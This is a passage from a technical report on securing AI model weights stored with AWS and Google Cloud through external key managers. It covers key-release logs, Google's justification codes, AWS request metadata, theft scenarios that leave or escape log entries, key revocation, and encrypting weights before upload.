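| A decryption in its own log with no CloudTrail entry | The developer's own equipment tested the key, or the CloudTrail entry is late | Somebody outside AWS KMS has the signing secret, or somebody at AWS suppressed the CloudTrail entry |
| A successful decryption in CloudTrail with no entry in its own log | The developer failed to collect entries from one of its machines | Somebody deleted the entry at the developer's end, or used a copy of the external key |
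| A failed decryption in CloudTrail with no entry in its own log | AWS refused the request under the customer's access policy, or the connection to the proxy failed | Somebody without permission is trying to read the weights |
| A successful decryption in its own log that CloudTrail lists as failed | The answer reached AWS KMS after its time limit of 250 milliseconds | Somebody at AWS kept the answer and recorded a failure |
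| Entries in both logs that name different callers | A fault in one of the logs | Somebody falsified the request or one of the logs |

The developer's own tests could cause many false alarms. AWS warns that if the proxy's health checks use a real external key, customers will see regular operations with no counterpart in CloudTrail, and it recommends a separate test key. Proxies may also decrypt each new ciphertext immediately to check it. The key manager's log would then contain a decryption for every upload, although AWS requested only an encryption. It is therefore better to compare CloudTrail with the proxy's log first, and then the proxy's log with the key manager's.

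A successful decryption that appears only in CloudTrail probably means the developer's logging failed, because a thief who could decrypt data keys without the key service would presumably also try to keep the theft out of CloudTrail. An entry that appears only in the developer's log is more worrying, once the developer has ruled out tests and delays.

Google Cloud customers can make a similar comparison with Cloud KMS audit logs if they have turned on data access logging. Google Cloud also publishes a running count of requests to the external key manager, which the developer can check against its own total. Agreement would prove little because Google controls the counter, but a persistent difference would need an explanation.

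### A proxy inside the provider's cloud

Some customers run the proxy on the provider's own machines. Entrust's *Deploy the AWS KMS XKS proxy*, a guide from a maker of security modules, sets up AWS's sample proxy on a computer rented from AWS. AWS also suggests sending the proxy's performance data to CloudWatch, AWS's monitoring service, so that customers can troubleshoot with figures from the proxy and AWS in one place. But if CloudWatch held the only copy of the key-release record, an intruder with control of AWS could delete or alter entries, and premise 3 would fail.

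Copying the log out of AWS would not help if an intruder had stopped the proxy from writing entries. The key manager's own log, outside AWS, would still exist, but it may contain much less, because the key manager's command format might have no field for AWS's request identifier or the caller's name. An intruder who controlled the proxy could then send decrypt commands that appear in the key manager's log with only a time and a key. The developer could compare the number of decryptions with CloudTrail's total but could not match individual requests with confidence.

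The proxy, the key manager and the log all need to be outside the provider's cloud, but the network equipment can stay in it. A developer that uses AWS's private connection needs a load balancer in AWS even if the proxy is in the developer's own building. AWS's *Choose an external key store proxy connectivity option* says that customers can use the private network only to carry traffic and keep the proxy outside AWS. Google's recommended layout for most customers also includes load balancers in Google Cloud. As long as the encrypted connection ends at the developer's own machine, this equipment can delay or drop a request but cannot read or change it.

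### A key service run by a partner company

Several companies will run the external key service for a customer, so the developer need not host it on its own premises. At the launch of Google's product, an audience member asked why someone who did not trust Google with a key should trust another cloud vendor. Lee replied that an attacker would then need two independent parties to collaborate, whereas a customer who leaves the key with Google relies on Google alone.

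His answer works well for decryption on Google Cloud and AWS, because both use double encryption, but less well for the record, which the partner could falsify alone.

The developer can catch a partner that deletes entries by comparing the partner's log with CloudTrail. It can also have the partner send each new entry immediately, so that any later change will be obvious. These checks would fail if the provider and partner colluded, or if one intruder broke into both.

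In Google's arrangement for partners, the partner sets up both the key manager and the customer's Cloud KMS project, the part of Google Cloud that uses the external keys. If the partner's staff keep permission to decrypt through that project, one company can direct both layers of decryption, which removes the separation that Lee described. The developer should find out who has that permission before it stores any weights.

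A court or auditor may give a partner's log more weight than the developer's own. Like the developer, the partner could compute AWS's signature, but it has less reason to invent a request.

### A leaked signing secret

AWS says that anyone who has the signing secret can make successful calls to the proxy. A thief who also had an encrypted data key from storage could send it for decryption and receive an answer. The answer would still be under AWS's inner layer of encryption, so an outsider couldn't use it to read the weights. (Azure appears to have no inner layer, so stolen credentials could be more dangerous there.)

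The leak would make entries in the developer's log less reliable, because a valid signature would no longer show that a request came from AWS. It would not make the log incomplete, because the thief's requests would still appear there. The thief could put any caller's name in the metadata, but an invented request identifier would have no match in CloudTrail, and a copied one would appear in the developer's log more than once.

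A proxy that requires AWS's client certificate will refuse a connection from anyone who has obtained only the secret, whether an outsider or a member of the provider's staff, because they lack the certificate's private key. The check does not protect against someone who controls AWS KMS itself, because that person can use both the secret and the certificate.

The developer should replace the secret regularly, and immediately if it suspects a leak. AWS recommends that the proxy accept two secrets at once during the change. The developer adds the new one to the proxy, gives it to AWS KMS, waits until all of AWS's machines have switched, and then removes the old one. Each request includes the identifier of the secret that signed it, so the proxy can still log attempts to use the old secret after it stops accepting them. AWS KMS no longer uses that secret by then, so an attempt would suggest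 that somebody else has a copy.

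## What a key request says about who is asking and why

Premise 4 is that each request contains accurate information about who is asking and why. Google attaches a justification code, which gives a reason but does not name a person. AWS attaches request metadata, which usually names the user or software behind the request but gives no reason. The provider's own systems supply this information in both cases.

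### Customer access and automated operations

Most requests for the weights should carry one of two codes. Google Cloud's *Justification reason codes* defines one of them, CUSTOMER_INITIATED_ACCESS, as meaning that someone used the customer's account to reach the customer's own data and that the customer's access rules allowed it. Requests should carry this code when the developer's software loads a model from Cloud Storage. A thief's request made with an engineer's stolen password would carry the same code, because the code depends on the account and not on who is using it.

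GOOGLE_INITIATED_SYSTEM_OPERATION covers automated work such as indexing, caching, backups and checks for data errors. It also covers work the customer has delegated to Google, such as running a managed instance group (virtual machines that Google creates and replaces automatically). A developer that serves a model from such a group may therefore see this code where it expected the one for customer access. Google says the service managing the group cannot see the unencrypted data.

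The developer can check requests coded as customer access against its own records. If one matches no job that the developer started, something is wrong, whoever sent it. The developer can't check requests coded as system operations this way, because only Google knows when it ran an operation such as a backup. An intruder at Google who could choose the code would probably pick one of these two, because the developer can't refuse either without disrupting its own work.

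### The seven-day warning

A Google administrator can reset a customer's root-access account, the one with the highest permissions. Anyone who then used that account would appear to be the customer. Presumably for this reason, Google has a second version of both routine codes, with MODIFIED_ in front. Requests carry the modified version if either of these things happened in the past seven days:

- A Google administrator reset the root-access account of the customer's organisation.
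- Google used emergency access on a resource in the same project or folder.

A proper request can carry the modified code. If the developer locked itself out and asked Google for a reset, every ordinary load of the model would carry that code for a week.

An intruder could also wait out the seven days. If somebody reset the account on 1 March and first used it to read the weights on 9 March, the request would carry the ordinary code. The developer would have had a warning only if something else had requested a key in the meantime, which is unlikely for an archived model. The developer could fix this by having a program read a small dummy file, encrypted under an external key, from the same project every day. The code on the next daily read would then reveal the reset.

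### Access by Google's staff

Five codes cover access that involves Google's personnel:

- CUSTOMER_INITIATED_SUPPORT: the customer asked for support. Google's example includes a case number.
- GOOGLE_INITIATED_SERVICE: staff are debugging a complex problem, repairing damaged storage or giving proactive support.
- GOOGLE_RESPONSE_TO_PRODUCTION_ALERT: staff are checking whether a suspected outage affects the customer, or recovering from one.
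- GOOGLE_INITIATED_REVIEW: staff are investigating security, fraud, abuse or compliance, for instance after a complaint from another customer.
- THIRD_PARTY_DATA_REQUEST: Google is responding to a legal demand, which may come from the customer itself.

Legal demands were a main reason for building the feature. Google product manager Bryce Buffaloe said in an October 2022 interview (GCP Podcast, *Assured Workloads with Key Access Justifications with Bryce Buffaloe and Seth Denney*) that Google created it for a large German bank worried about changes in data privacy rules. He said that if authorities tried to seize a customer's data, Google would have to send the customer a request with a justification, and the customer could deny the request. The authorities could still go to the developer directly.

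In a white paper, Google Cloud (2020) said it notifies customers of legal demands when the law permits. It is unclear whether Google would still send the THIRD_PARTY_DATA_REQUEST code if a court had forbidden it to tell the customer.

### Codes that give little or no reason

REASON_UNSPECIFIED means Key Access Justifications is on but no reason is available, perhaps because of a bug or a temporary error. Some key managers display it as a blank. If the justification field is missing, the feature is not on for that customer. The developer's log should distinguish the two cases, because only a blank may clear up by itself.

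REASON_NOT_EXPECTED means that at least one service handling the request does not support justifications, or supports them only in a preview version.

Google Cloud uses the code CUSTOMER_AUTHORIZED_WORKFLOW_SERVICING when an internal fault prevents its systems from producing a more precise one, so despite its name, the code does not show that the customer approved a particular piece of work. The request could come from the customer, an automated system, or Google staff answering a support case or protecting the service's reliability. A developer that denies the staff codes but allows this one could therefore still permit some of the same staff access. Services that do not support justifications may also produce this code.

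Google recommends allowing this code, since a denial during a fault could cause an outage, and promises to start fixing any fault immediately. That is good advice for a company that mainly fears downtime, but a developer that mainly fears theft should probably deny the code and have an engineer on call who can allow it temporarily once Google has confirmed a fault. Allowing the code and sending an alert would not be enough, because the alert would come after the data key was already in the cloud.

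### A sample policy for weights

A developer could use the following policy for a model that it loads every day.

| Code | Decision | What a denial would break |
|---|---|---|
| CUSTOMER_INITIATED_ACCESS | Allow | Loading the model |
| GOOGLE_INITIATED_SYSTEM_OPERATION | Allow | Backups, error checks and work delegated to Google |
| Both MODIFIED codes | Deny until an engineer finds the cause | New loads and automated operations, for a week or longer |
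| CUSTOMER_INITIATED_SUPPORT | Deny, except during a case that needs it | Support that requires reading the files |
| GOOGLE_INITIATED_SERVICE | Deny | Repairs that require readable data |
| GOOGLE_RESPONSE_TO_PRODUCTION_ALERT | Deny | Some recovery work after an outage |
| GOOGLE_INITIATED_REVIEW | Deny | Google's checks of the files for malware or abuse |
| THIRD_PARTY_DATA_REQUEST | Deny, subject to legal advice | Google's ability to hand over readable files |
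| REASON_UNSPECIFIED | Deny | Legitimate loads during some faults at Google |
| REASON_NOT_EXPECTED | Deny | Use of the weights in services without full support |
| CUSTOMER_AUTHORIZED_WORKFLOW_SERVICING | Deny until Google confirms a fault | Legitimate loads during a fault, and use in unsupported services |

Google Cloud's *Configure Key Access Justifications with Cloud KMS and Cloud HSM* describes the two codes that the policy always allows as "essential for normal functioning". The customer can also deny every code in Google's console, but Google does not recommend this because nobody can then use the key. A developer may want that for an archived model, and it can lift the ban when it wants the model back. In the meantime, Google's automated checks may be unable to detect damage to the files.

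The developer shouldn't rely on the settings that come with its key manager. The sample rule in Thales' guide accepts nine of the twelve codes, including legal demands, Google's own reviews and unspecified reasons, but leaves out CUSTOMER_AUTHORIZED_WORKFLOW_SERVICING, the one Google specifically recommends allowing. According to an older version of the guide, a new connection accepts all clients and all supported reasons by default, so a developer that kept these defaults would log the codes without blocking any.

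A policy like this works against a Google employee who uses the normal tools, since those tools should produce an accurate code, but not against an intruder who can make Google's systems send CUSTOMER_INITIATED_ACCESS.

### Who enforces the policy

Google's Cloud KMS can enforce the policy itself. The customer stores a list of allowed codes with the key, and Cloud KMS refuses requests with any other code. Google Cloud's instructions for this setup cover keys that Google holds, for customers in its Japan Regions control package. For these keys, Google's systems produce the code, compare it with the policy and log the result, so the developer relies on Google at every step. Anyone with permission to update the key in the developer's Google account can also change the list, including a thief with an administrator's password.

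With certain key managers, Google Cloud lets the external key service enforce the policy instead of Cloud KMS. The code still comes from Google, but the developer's own service refuses the request and can log the refusal. Someone who had taken over the developer's Google account could not loosen the policy without also getting into the key manager.

For stored data, a refusal by the external key service also has none of the exceptions in Access Approval, a separate product that lets customers approve or reject access by Google personnel. In 2020, those exceptions covered access during outages and security incidents, and access required by law.

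### Which customers and services the codes cover

Key Access Justifications comes only with Assured Workloads, and the control package determines how the customer can use the justification codes. Some regional packages only log the codes. Others let the customer allow or deny them, and only certain sovereign packages let an external key manager enforce the policy. An AI developer would need a package of this last kind that also covers the regions and chips it needs.

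The codes may also start late. New keys get them immediately, but existing keys may not get them until up to 24 hours after the customer enrols. With an external key manager, the codes can take up to 24 hours to start after the Assured Workloads folder is created, and Google Cloud advises customers not to reject requests in production during that time. The developer should therefore set up the folder at least a day before uploading any weights.

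Support varies by service. If a service's support for justifications is not yet generally available, Google does not guarantee which codes it will produce. As of September 2025, Google also exempted three features of Compute Engine and Persistent Disk:

- *Local SSDs*
- *Automatic restart*, which starts a virtual machine again after a failure
- *Machine image operations*, which copy a whole virtual machine, including its disks

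Machine images are the most worrying of these for weights. If an engineer loads a model onto a machine's disk and somebody later makes an image of that machine, the image contains a copy of the model, and the developer may not receive a justification for the operation. Google also limits the feature to the moment when stored data become readable, so no justification code covers later access to weights in a machine's memory.

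### What stands behind the codes

Google made a public promise about the codes when it announced the feature. In *Key Access Justifications*, Valente (2019), a Google product manager, committed Google Cloud to "protect the integrity of our controls and the justifications". The feature was then in alpha for a select number of customers with external keys. It was to apply only to decrypting stored data in BigQuery, Google's data analysis service, and in Compute Engine with its persistent disks. Valente did not mention Cloud Storage, where a developer would be likely to keep its master copy of the weights.

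Valente also wrote that Google would have "no way" to decrypt stored data without the customer's approval. That claim rests mostly on the encryption, but the integrity commitment is meant to stop Google from getting that approval by giving a false reason. The announcement does not say who checks that Google keeps the commitment or what a customer could claim if Google broke it. A developer should ask for contract terms covering both.

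Google's internal controls offer some technical support for the promise. Denney, the feature's technical lead, said in the GCP Podcast interview that Google's systems send justifications automatically whenever they need to use an external key. An employee therefore shouldn't be able to type in a convenient reason, and would have to alter the software or misuse a tool. Google Cloud's white paper described several obstacles to this as of October 2020:

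- An automated check looks for proper review and authorisation of software before it runs on Google's production systems.
- Staff who want access to customer data must give a reason, such as a support ticket, which the access tool evaluates.
- Some tools require a second employee's authorisation.
- Only the legal team can create a valid justification for a legal demand.

Customers cannot see the logs that Google uses to detect unreviewed software. The white paper says that Google's own team and independent auditors regularly audit its internal controls, but does not say whether they compare justification codes with the real reasons for requests. Denney said that outside partners hold Google to account and that Thales had vetted the product in extensive discussions. Thales sells key managers for use with Google Cloud, so it has the expertise to ask hard questions and a commercial interest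 in the product's success.

Buffaloe also argued that signed approvals take spoofing "off the table". Customers can choose to have their external key sign each approval of staff access. The signature shows that the customer approved the request, which makes an approval hard to fake, but the stated reason for the request could still be false.

Denney described the arrangement as suitable for customers who trust Google's code but not its individual employees. Premise 4 is fairly strong against a single dishonest employee, who would have to get past several controls to falsify a justification code. It is much weaker against an intruder who controls the systems that generate the codes, and it fails if Google itself decides to lie. A developer most wants an independent record in those last two cases.

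### What AWS sends

AWS's specification for the proxy lists these fields for a decrypt request.

| Field | Contents | Always present? |
|---|---|---|
| awsPrincipalArn | The user or role that called AWS KMS. If an AWS service made the call for itself, the service's name or "AWS Internal" | Yes |
| kmsKeyArn | The key entry in AWS KMS, including its region and the account that owns it | Yes |
| kmsOperation | The operation that led to the request, either Decrypt or ReEncrypt at present | Yes |
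| kmsRequestId | The identifier that also appears in CloudTrail | Yes |
| kmsViaService | The AWS service that made the call on a customer's behalf | No |
| awsSourceVpc | The customer's private network from which the call came | Only if the call used a private entry point and the caller owns the key |
| awsSourceVpce | The private entry point that the call used | Same as awsSourceVpc |

The fields in AWS's requests show who made a request better than Google's codes do. In AWS's example, a user called Alice decrypts something through Elastic Block Store, and the developer can ask her whether she did. Google's request identifies only the software account for the project.

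No AWS field records the reason for a key request or whether an AWS employee was involved, so a developer could not write a rule for AWS that denies support staff but allows automated backups. The value "AWS Internal" is particularly unhelpful because it does not name the service.

The developer's proxy can still use the metadata to limit access. For a model stored in S3, a rule could allow a decrypt request only if all of these are true:

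- The caller is the role that the developer's model-loading software uses.
- The service is S3.
- The operation is Decrypt.

This rule would block an engineer who tried to download the weights from a personal account, and any request from "AWS Internal". It would also block ReEncrypt, which the developer could otherwise use to move its data keys to a new key-encryption key. The rule must exempt health checks, which AWS says the proxy has to answer without applying the customer's rules.

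A rule that also required awsSourceVpc would be riskier. AWS includes that field only when the call to AWS KMS comes through the customer's private entry point. When S3 makes the call for the customer, the field is probably missing, and the rule would then block ordinary loads.

AWS may add operations later. A proxy must not reject an unfamiliar operation as malformed, but the customer's own rules may deny it. A rule that lists the allowed operations, like the one above, therefore protects the developer from operations AWS adds after the rule is written.

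AWS expects the proxy to verify the signature on the request but not the metadata, and the caller's name could already have been false when AWS KMS signed the request. As with Google, the developer's best check is its own records. If the log shows that the model-loading role opened the weights at 3 a.m., the developer can see whether its software was loading a model then.

### Which weights somebody opened

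None of the AWS metadata fields contains the name of the file someone wants to read, and Google's requests probably don't include it either. A policy in Thales' key manager can check a Google request's software account and justification code. For machines that encrypt their memory, it can also check the zone, project and machine name. It cannot check the name of a stored object, which suggests that Google does not send one.

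A program that calls AWS KMS can provide a clue outside the request's metadata by adding an *encryption context*, a label for the data it wants to protect. Elastic Block Store uses the disk's identifier, according to AWS's *Encryption context*, and AWS suggests using part of the file path for a file. S3 seems to do something similar, since the file's name appears in CloudTrail by default.

AWS KMS uses this label as additional authenticated data, according to AWS's *kmsEncryptionContext*. The cipher does not encrypt such data but ties them to the ciphertext. The proxy's interface has an optional field for them. Let a be the contents of that field at the upload, w the data key under AWS's inner layer of encryption, and k the external key. Encryption then produces a ciphertext C and a check value t:

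(C, t) = Enc(k, w, a)

A later decryption succeeds only if the request contains the same a:

Dec(k, C, t, a′) = w if a′ = a, and fails otherwise

A key request can succeed with a false name for the caller, but not with a label that differs from the one supplied at the upload. The label would therefore mislead the developer only if somebody had supplied a false one at that point.

It is less certain that the developer can read the label. The example in AWS's specification is the text "project=nile,department=marketing" in a standard encoding that anyone can reverse, but AWS does not promise there that the field will contain the encryption context in readable form. The developer can find out by uploading a test file and looking at the request. Even an unreadable label would be useful if it differed for each file, because the developer could save it at upload and look for it in later requests.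 AWS tells proxies to log the request metadata, which does not include this field, so the developer has to make sure its proxy logs the field too.

A simpler method that works with both providers is for the developer to use a separate external key for each *checkpoint*, a saved copy of the weights from one point in training. Every request must identify the external key, and decryption fails with the wrong one, so a successful request reliably shows which checkpoint the data key belongs to. AWS already requires a different external key for each key entry within a key store. The developer would need to create one entry per checkpoint and select that entry when uploading the checkpoint's files.

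The number of key releases gives a rough idea of how much somebody read. Suppose a checkpoint has 300 files, each with its own data key, and S3 Bucket Keys are off. Reading the whole checkpoint would normally take at least 300 key releases. A single release might be an engineer inspecting one file, but 300 releases outside any scheduled load would suggest that somebody had copied the model.

Separate keys also allow separate policies, so the developer can deny every request for its archived checkpoints and still load the current model. The developer should use meaningless key identifiers, because AWS stores the identifiers and an intruder there could use a name such as "best-model-final" to decide which files to steal.

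## Which thefts of weights leave an entry and which do not

Premise 1, that nobody can decrypt the stored weights without the external key, fails for anyone who already has a readable data key. The provider's systems have one every time they store or load a file. Whether a theft leaves an entry in the developer's record therefore depends on whether the thief needs a data key and, if so, where the thief gets it.

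### Four events, only one of them logged

Stealing a model from storage usually involves four events:

- *Key request*: the provider's key management system sends an encrypted data key to the developer's key service.
- *Decryption*: a storage service or disk hardware uses the readable data key to decrypt the file.
- *Read*: a program or a person receives the readable weights.
- *Copy out*: somebody sends the weights to a machine outside the developer's control.

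The key-release record counts only key requests. In an ordinary load from S3, the decryption and the read follow straight after the key request, but the record can still have more or fewer entries than there were reads.

Uploading a file in several parts probably adds decrypt entries even when nobody reads the weights. AWS requires permission both to decrypt and to generate a data key for these uploads, which suggests that S3 sends decrypt requests during them. Weights can also be read without adding an entry, because a machine that already has the data key or the decrypted weights doesn't need to send another decrypt request.

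The record does not show whether a copy was sent out. If a thief loads the model and sends it abroad, the key requests look the same as those for a load that stays in the data centre. Sending 2 TB over a 1 gigabit per second connection takes about four and a half hours, and the record might gain no entries in that time. To notice the transfer, the developer would have to monitor the network traffic leaving its machines.

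### The provider had the data key first

AWS KMS generates each data key and then calls the external key service to encrypt it. *Akeso* (Gloudemans, Niroula and colleagues, 2025) reviews the encryption options in Google Cloud Storage, including external keys, and concludes that Google also generates the data key in all of them and can therefore decrypt the data. It describes the options at Amazon and Microsoft as similar.

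AWS can limit how many of its systems receive a new key in readable form. The AWS KMS operation GenerateDataKeyWithoutPlaintext gives the calling service only the encrypted copy. But AWS KMS still creates the readable key, and the developer has to trust AWS to destroy it.

A data key copied at upload can decrypt the file for as long as the file stays unchanged. Replacing the external key doesn't prevent this, because it changes only the key that encrypts the data key. Gloudemans and colleagues explain that Google Cloud Storage gives an object a new data key only when the customer modifies the object. Nobody edits a finished checkpoint, so a data key copied in March would still decrypt the file in December.

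The developer can force a change of data key by rewriting every file under a new one. This shuts out a thief who has the old key but hasn't yet copied the encrypted file, but not a thief who already has both. The provider also generates the new data key.

The developer can protect the weights better by generating the data key itself and encrypting them on its own machines before upload, so that the provider has no data key for them at that point. Gloudemans and colleagues object that this makes later key changes expensive, because the developer has to download, re-encrypt and upload everything again, which costs at least four times as much in network fees as re-encrypting in the cloud. That matters less for a checkpoint the developer never plans to re-encrypt. But the servers that run the model still need the key, so the protection is complete only until the weights are first loaded in the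 cloud.

Akeso, the system that Gloudemans and colleagues built, re-encrypts files in the cloud without revealing their contents to the programs that do the work. In their tests it re-encrypted a 10 GB store 2.5 times as fast as fetching and re-encrypting each file, and cost 15.6 to 19.3% more per month than the provider's own options. Its threat model assumes that the provider deletes old versions of a file, so a developer worried about its provider would still be relying on the same kind of promise.

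### A model stored as 400 objects

Suppose a model has one trillion parameters, stored at two bytes each:

10¹² × 2 bytes = 2 × 10¹² bytes = 2 TB

The developer splits it into 400 files, or *objects*, of 5 GB. If each object has its own data key and the storage service keeps no keys between requests, the number of key requests is

R = n × p × m

where n is the number of objects, p is the number of parts in which a reader fetches each object, and m is the number of full reads. One server that fetches each object whole makes 400 key requests. If it fetches each object in 50 parts, it makes 20,000, because without S3 Bucket Keys, S3 calls AWS KMS for every request against an encrypted object, according to AWS's *Reducing the cost of SSE-KMS with Amazon S3 Bucket Keys*.

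Other settings give very different counts for the same 2 TB:

| Where the model is stored | Key requests for one full read | Key requests if the same reader repeats it soon afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| S3 without Bucket Keys, objects fetched whole | 400 | 400 |
| S3 without Bucket Keys, objects fetched in 50 parts | 20,000 | 20,000 |
| S3 with Bucket Keys, all objects under one bucket key | As few as 1 | 0 while S3 keeps the bucket key |
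| Google Cloud Storage, objects fetched whole | Probably 400 | 400, or fewer if Google reuses data keys |
| One Elastic Block Store disk | 1, when the disk is attached | 0 while it stays attached |

**S3 Bucket Keys** add a key between the external key and the data keys. S3 uses this bucket key to create data keys for new objects over a limited period, and stores an encrypted copy of it. When somebody first reads one of those objects, S3 sends AWS KMS a request to decrypt the bucket key, uses it to derive the object's data key, and keeps the decrypted bucket key for a limited time. This description of reads comes from an answer on AWS re:Post, Amazon's support forum, under *decrypt objects that have been encrypted with a short living bucket key*. If S3 created six bucket keys during a long upload, a full read would need at least six key requests instead of one.

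AWS says Bucket Keys can cut the cost of requests to AWS KMS by up to 99%. A 99% cut would reduce the 400 requests to four. Bucket Keys also make the log less detailed, because CloudTrail lists the bucket instead of the object.

S3 fetches a bucket key at least once for each requester. It treats different roles, different accounts, and the same role with different restrictions as separate requesters. An engineer who reads the weights from a personal account therefore leaves an entry, even if the model-loading software has just read them. A thief who uses the loading software's own role might leave none. AWS confirms that later requests under a bucket key cause no call to AWS KMS and no check against the key's access policy, so the developer's proxy never receives those requests and can't refuse them.

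Bucket Keys work with external key stores, so the developer has to make sure they are off. This means checking each object as well as the bucket, because an upload request can override the bucket's setting for a single object. S3 reports the setting for each object, and a short program could check all 400.

Oracle's *improve object storage throughput with bucket keys*, however, recommends a similar feature in Oracle's cloud for AI systems that repeatedly load models or checkpoints. Fewer key requests make loading cheaper and faster, but each entry then covers more reads.

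In **Google Cloud Storage**, each read of an object probably makes one key request. This is because the project's software account decrypts the object when somebody reads it, and Google Cloud counts decryptions under external keys against the customer's quota and contacts the key manager for every such request. However, Google doesn't specify whether Cloud Storage ever reuses a readable data key for a second read. The developer could test this by uploading 400 dummy objects, reading them all twice within a minute and counting the entries. It should repeat the test occasionally in case Google changes the behaviour.

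**An attached disk** leaves the least detailed record. AWS generates one data key for each Elastic Block Store disk, decrypts it when the customer attaches the disk to a virtual machine, and keeps the readable key in memory until the disk is detached, according to AWS's *How Amazon EBS encryption works*. A developer that puts the whole model on one disk therefore gets one entry when the disk is attached, even if the machine then reads it a thousand times over six months. Google's disks probably behave similarly, since the customer's key also encrypts data keys rather than the data itself, according to Google Cloud's *Protect resources with Cloud KMS keys*.

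Many objects therefore make a more useful record than one disk, whose single entry shows only when somebody attached it.

### Stolen storage media

Someone who carries disks out of a data centre leaves no entry, but normally can't decrypt them without requesting the key, which would leave one.

The exception is a thief who also has the unencrypted data keys, perhaps from an accomplice who copied them during the upload. That thief can decrypt the weights on their own computers without leaving an entry in the record.

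If the developer learns of the theft some other way, it can move its own copy of the weights to a new external key before deleting the old one. The stolen disks are then permanently unreadable to anyone who hasn't already obtained the data keys. This is one of the few cases in which the developer can still act after the files are stolen.

### A provider employee using the normal systems

If an employee at the provider uses a support or repair tool to open stored weights, the tool needs a data key, so the developer's key service receives a request. Google attaches one of its codes for staff access, and the developer can refuse the request. The AWS request might name only a service or "AWS Internal".

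The employee leaves no new entry by working on a system that already has the data key, such as one with the disk attached. AWS has made this harder. According to AWS's *Putting the pieces together*, AWS KMS encrypts a disk's data key for one particular server before sending it. Only that server's Nitro Card, the hardware that handles disk traffic, can decrypt the key, and the card keeps it only in volatile memory while the disk is in use. An employee who intercepted the encrypted key elsewhere in AWS's network could not read it.

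AWS also says that its servers can use a customer's key only after the customer has recently authorised it, so staff shouldn't be able to attach a customer's disk on their own. These controls make theft by a single employee much harder, but they protect less against an intruder who controls AWS's systems.

### A copy from a running server's memory

A server that runs the model has the readable weights in its memory. Someone who copies them from there doesn't need a data key, so the copying causes no key request. The latest entry would be from when the server loaded the model, which could have happened legitimately weeks earlier.

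Google's justification codes don't cover such access, so refusing every code would not help once the server had loaded the weights.

This is the most serious gap for a company that sells access to its models, because its most valuable weights are likely to be in the memory of many servers at all times. Hardware that encrypts memory during use is meant to close this gap, and the developer can require such hardware before releasing the key.

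### An intruder with the developer's credentials

Gloudemans and colleagues list breaches at Capital One, Dropbox, LastPass and Microsoft that involved stolen credentials or compromised keys. An intruder who used a developer's valid credentials to download weights from S3 would normally leave entries, but those entries would look like the developer's own work.

The number of key requests may reveal an intruder. Suppose the developer's software loaded the model three times on Tuesday, fetching each object whole and making 400 key requests per load. The log should contain 1,200 requests. If it contains 1,600, somebody may have read the entire model a fourth time. Comparing counts works best if every load makes the same number of requests, because retries and changing part sizes could hide the extra ones.

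With S3 Bucket Keys on, an intruder who used the loading software's role shortly after a real load might add nothing to the count. Logging in to a server that had already loaded the weights would add nothing under any setting.

Someone with stolen credentials might also be able to copy the objects into storage under an ordinary provider-held key. The copying would produce about as many decrypt entries as one normal load, and the thief could then read the copies without the external key. The developer should therefore investigate any unexplained full read, even if it happened only once.

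### A legal order served on the provider

If the authorities order the provider to hand over stored files, and it hands them over encrypted, this leaves no entry. The authorities would then have the same material as a thief with the disks, though they might also get some metadata. Google Cloud encrypts object names and most other metadata with its own keys, so it can disclose those without asking the developer.

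If the provider tries to decrypt the files through its normal systems, the developer receives a key request. Google has a separate justification code for such requests. The developer can refuse the request, subject to its own legal duties.

The provider doesn't need to make a key request if it takes the weights from a running server or uses a data key it already has. Encryption doesn't settle whether a court could require either. An external key gives the developer a chance to contest an order for weights that are not in use, but much less of a chance if the provider's machines are running the model.

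### What revoking the key stops

A developer that sees a suspicious entry can refuse all further requests. On AWS, disconnecting the external key store blocks new uses of the key almost immediately, according to AWS's *How unusable KMS keys affect data keys*. Data keys already in use are unaffected. An attached disk keeps working until somebody detaches it, and the next attempt to attach it will fail. S3 can likewise keep using a bucket key until it expires.

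Google Cloud customers can disable a key version, which prevents anyone from downloading, copying or rewriting the objects it protects, though the objects can still be deleted. Customers can enable the version again later, but destroying it makes the objects permanently unreadable. Rotating the key doesn't by itself revoke access to old files, because the old versions remain available for them.

A virtual machine can keep running after the developer revokes the key. Google Cloud lets customers choose whether the machine stops when that happens, and by default it does not. A developer with an external key should choose the stop option and then test whether a refusal by its own key service triggers it, since Google might treat a refusal differently from disabling the key in Cloud KMS.

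To cut off access as fully as possible, the developer would need to:

1. Refuse all requests at its own key service.
2. Stop every server that has the weights in memory and detach every disk that contains them.
3. Try to read an object with a role that read it recently, and repeat the test until it fails.
4. Go through the earlier entries to find out which data keys somebody may have taken.

On its own, the developer can only refuse key requests and review its own log. It relies on the provider's systems to stop the servers, detach the disks and discard the cached keys. If an intruder controls those systems, the developer can stop further key releases but can't be sure that it has ended the access. It also can't take back weights that somebody has already copied.

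### Why the record is still useful for weights out of use

A developer has many weights that no server is running, such as old checkpoints, retired models and a new model awaiting release. An external key greatly reduces the time during which the provider's systems can decrypt these weights.

Suppose the developer takes half an hour to upload a checkpoint and half an hour each time to load it, and loads it twice during the next year. If the provider's systems delete the data keys promptly, they have readable keys for about an hour and a half out of 8,760 hours. With a provider-held key, those systems could decrypt the checkpoint at any time in the year.

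A thief who wants the checkpoint outside those periods must either cause a key request or already have a copy of the data keys. To have kept a copy, the thief must have been in the right system during the upload or a load, got around the deletion of the keys, and known that the file would be worth decrypting later. A patient state agency inside the provider could do this, but a thief who first gets in six months after the last load and finds the encrypted files would have to cause a key request.

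The record can also help after a break-in. Suppose a provider announces in September that an intruder had been in its storage systems since June. The developer last loaded an archived model in March, and its key service has logged no requests for that model since. If the provider deleted the March data keys and no other copies exist, the intruder could not have decrypted the archived model. The developer could not conclude the same about the model it was serving to users, because those weights were already in the servers' memory when the intruder arrived.

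## Releasing keys only to machines that prove what they run

With an ordinary external key, the provider's key management system still generates each data key and recovers it after every approved request. Two changes prevent that system from handling the data key. First, the developer can encrypt the weights before uploading them and have its own loading program request the data key directly from the developer's key service. Second, the key service can require attestation, a signed statement about the software a machine is running, and encrypt the data key so that only that machine can decrypt it.

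### Encrypting the weights before upload

For each file, a program on the developer's own computers generates a data key d, encrypts the file with it and sends d to the developer's key service. The service returns an encrypted copy:

C = E_ext(d)

The program uploads the encrypted file with C. When a rented server needs the weights, the developer's loading program downloads both and sends C to the key service, which returns d over an encrypted connection. The loading program then decrypts the file in the server's memory.

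The storage service therefore never handles readable weights, and the provider's key management system never handles d. Cloud Storage still adds its own encryption layer, but Google Cloud's *Split-trust Encryption Tool* calls the customer's layer the primary protection. Cached keys in S3 or an attached disk no longer hide reads, because they decrypt only the provider's layer.

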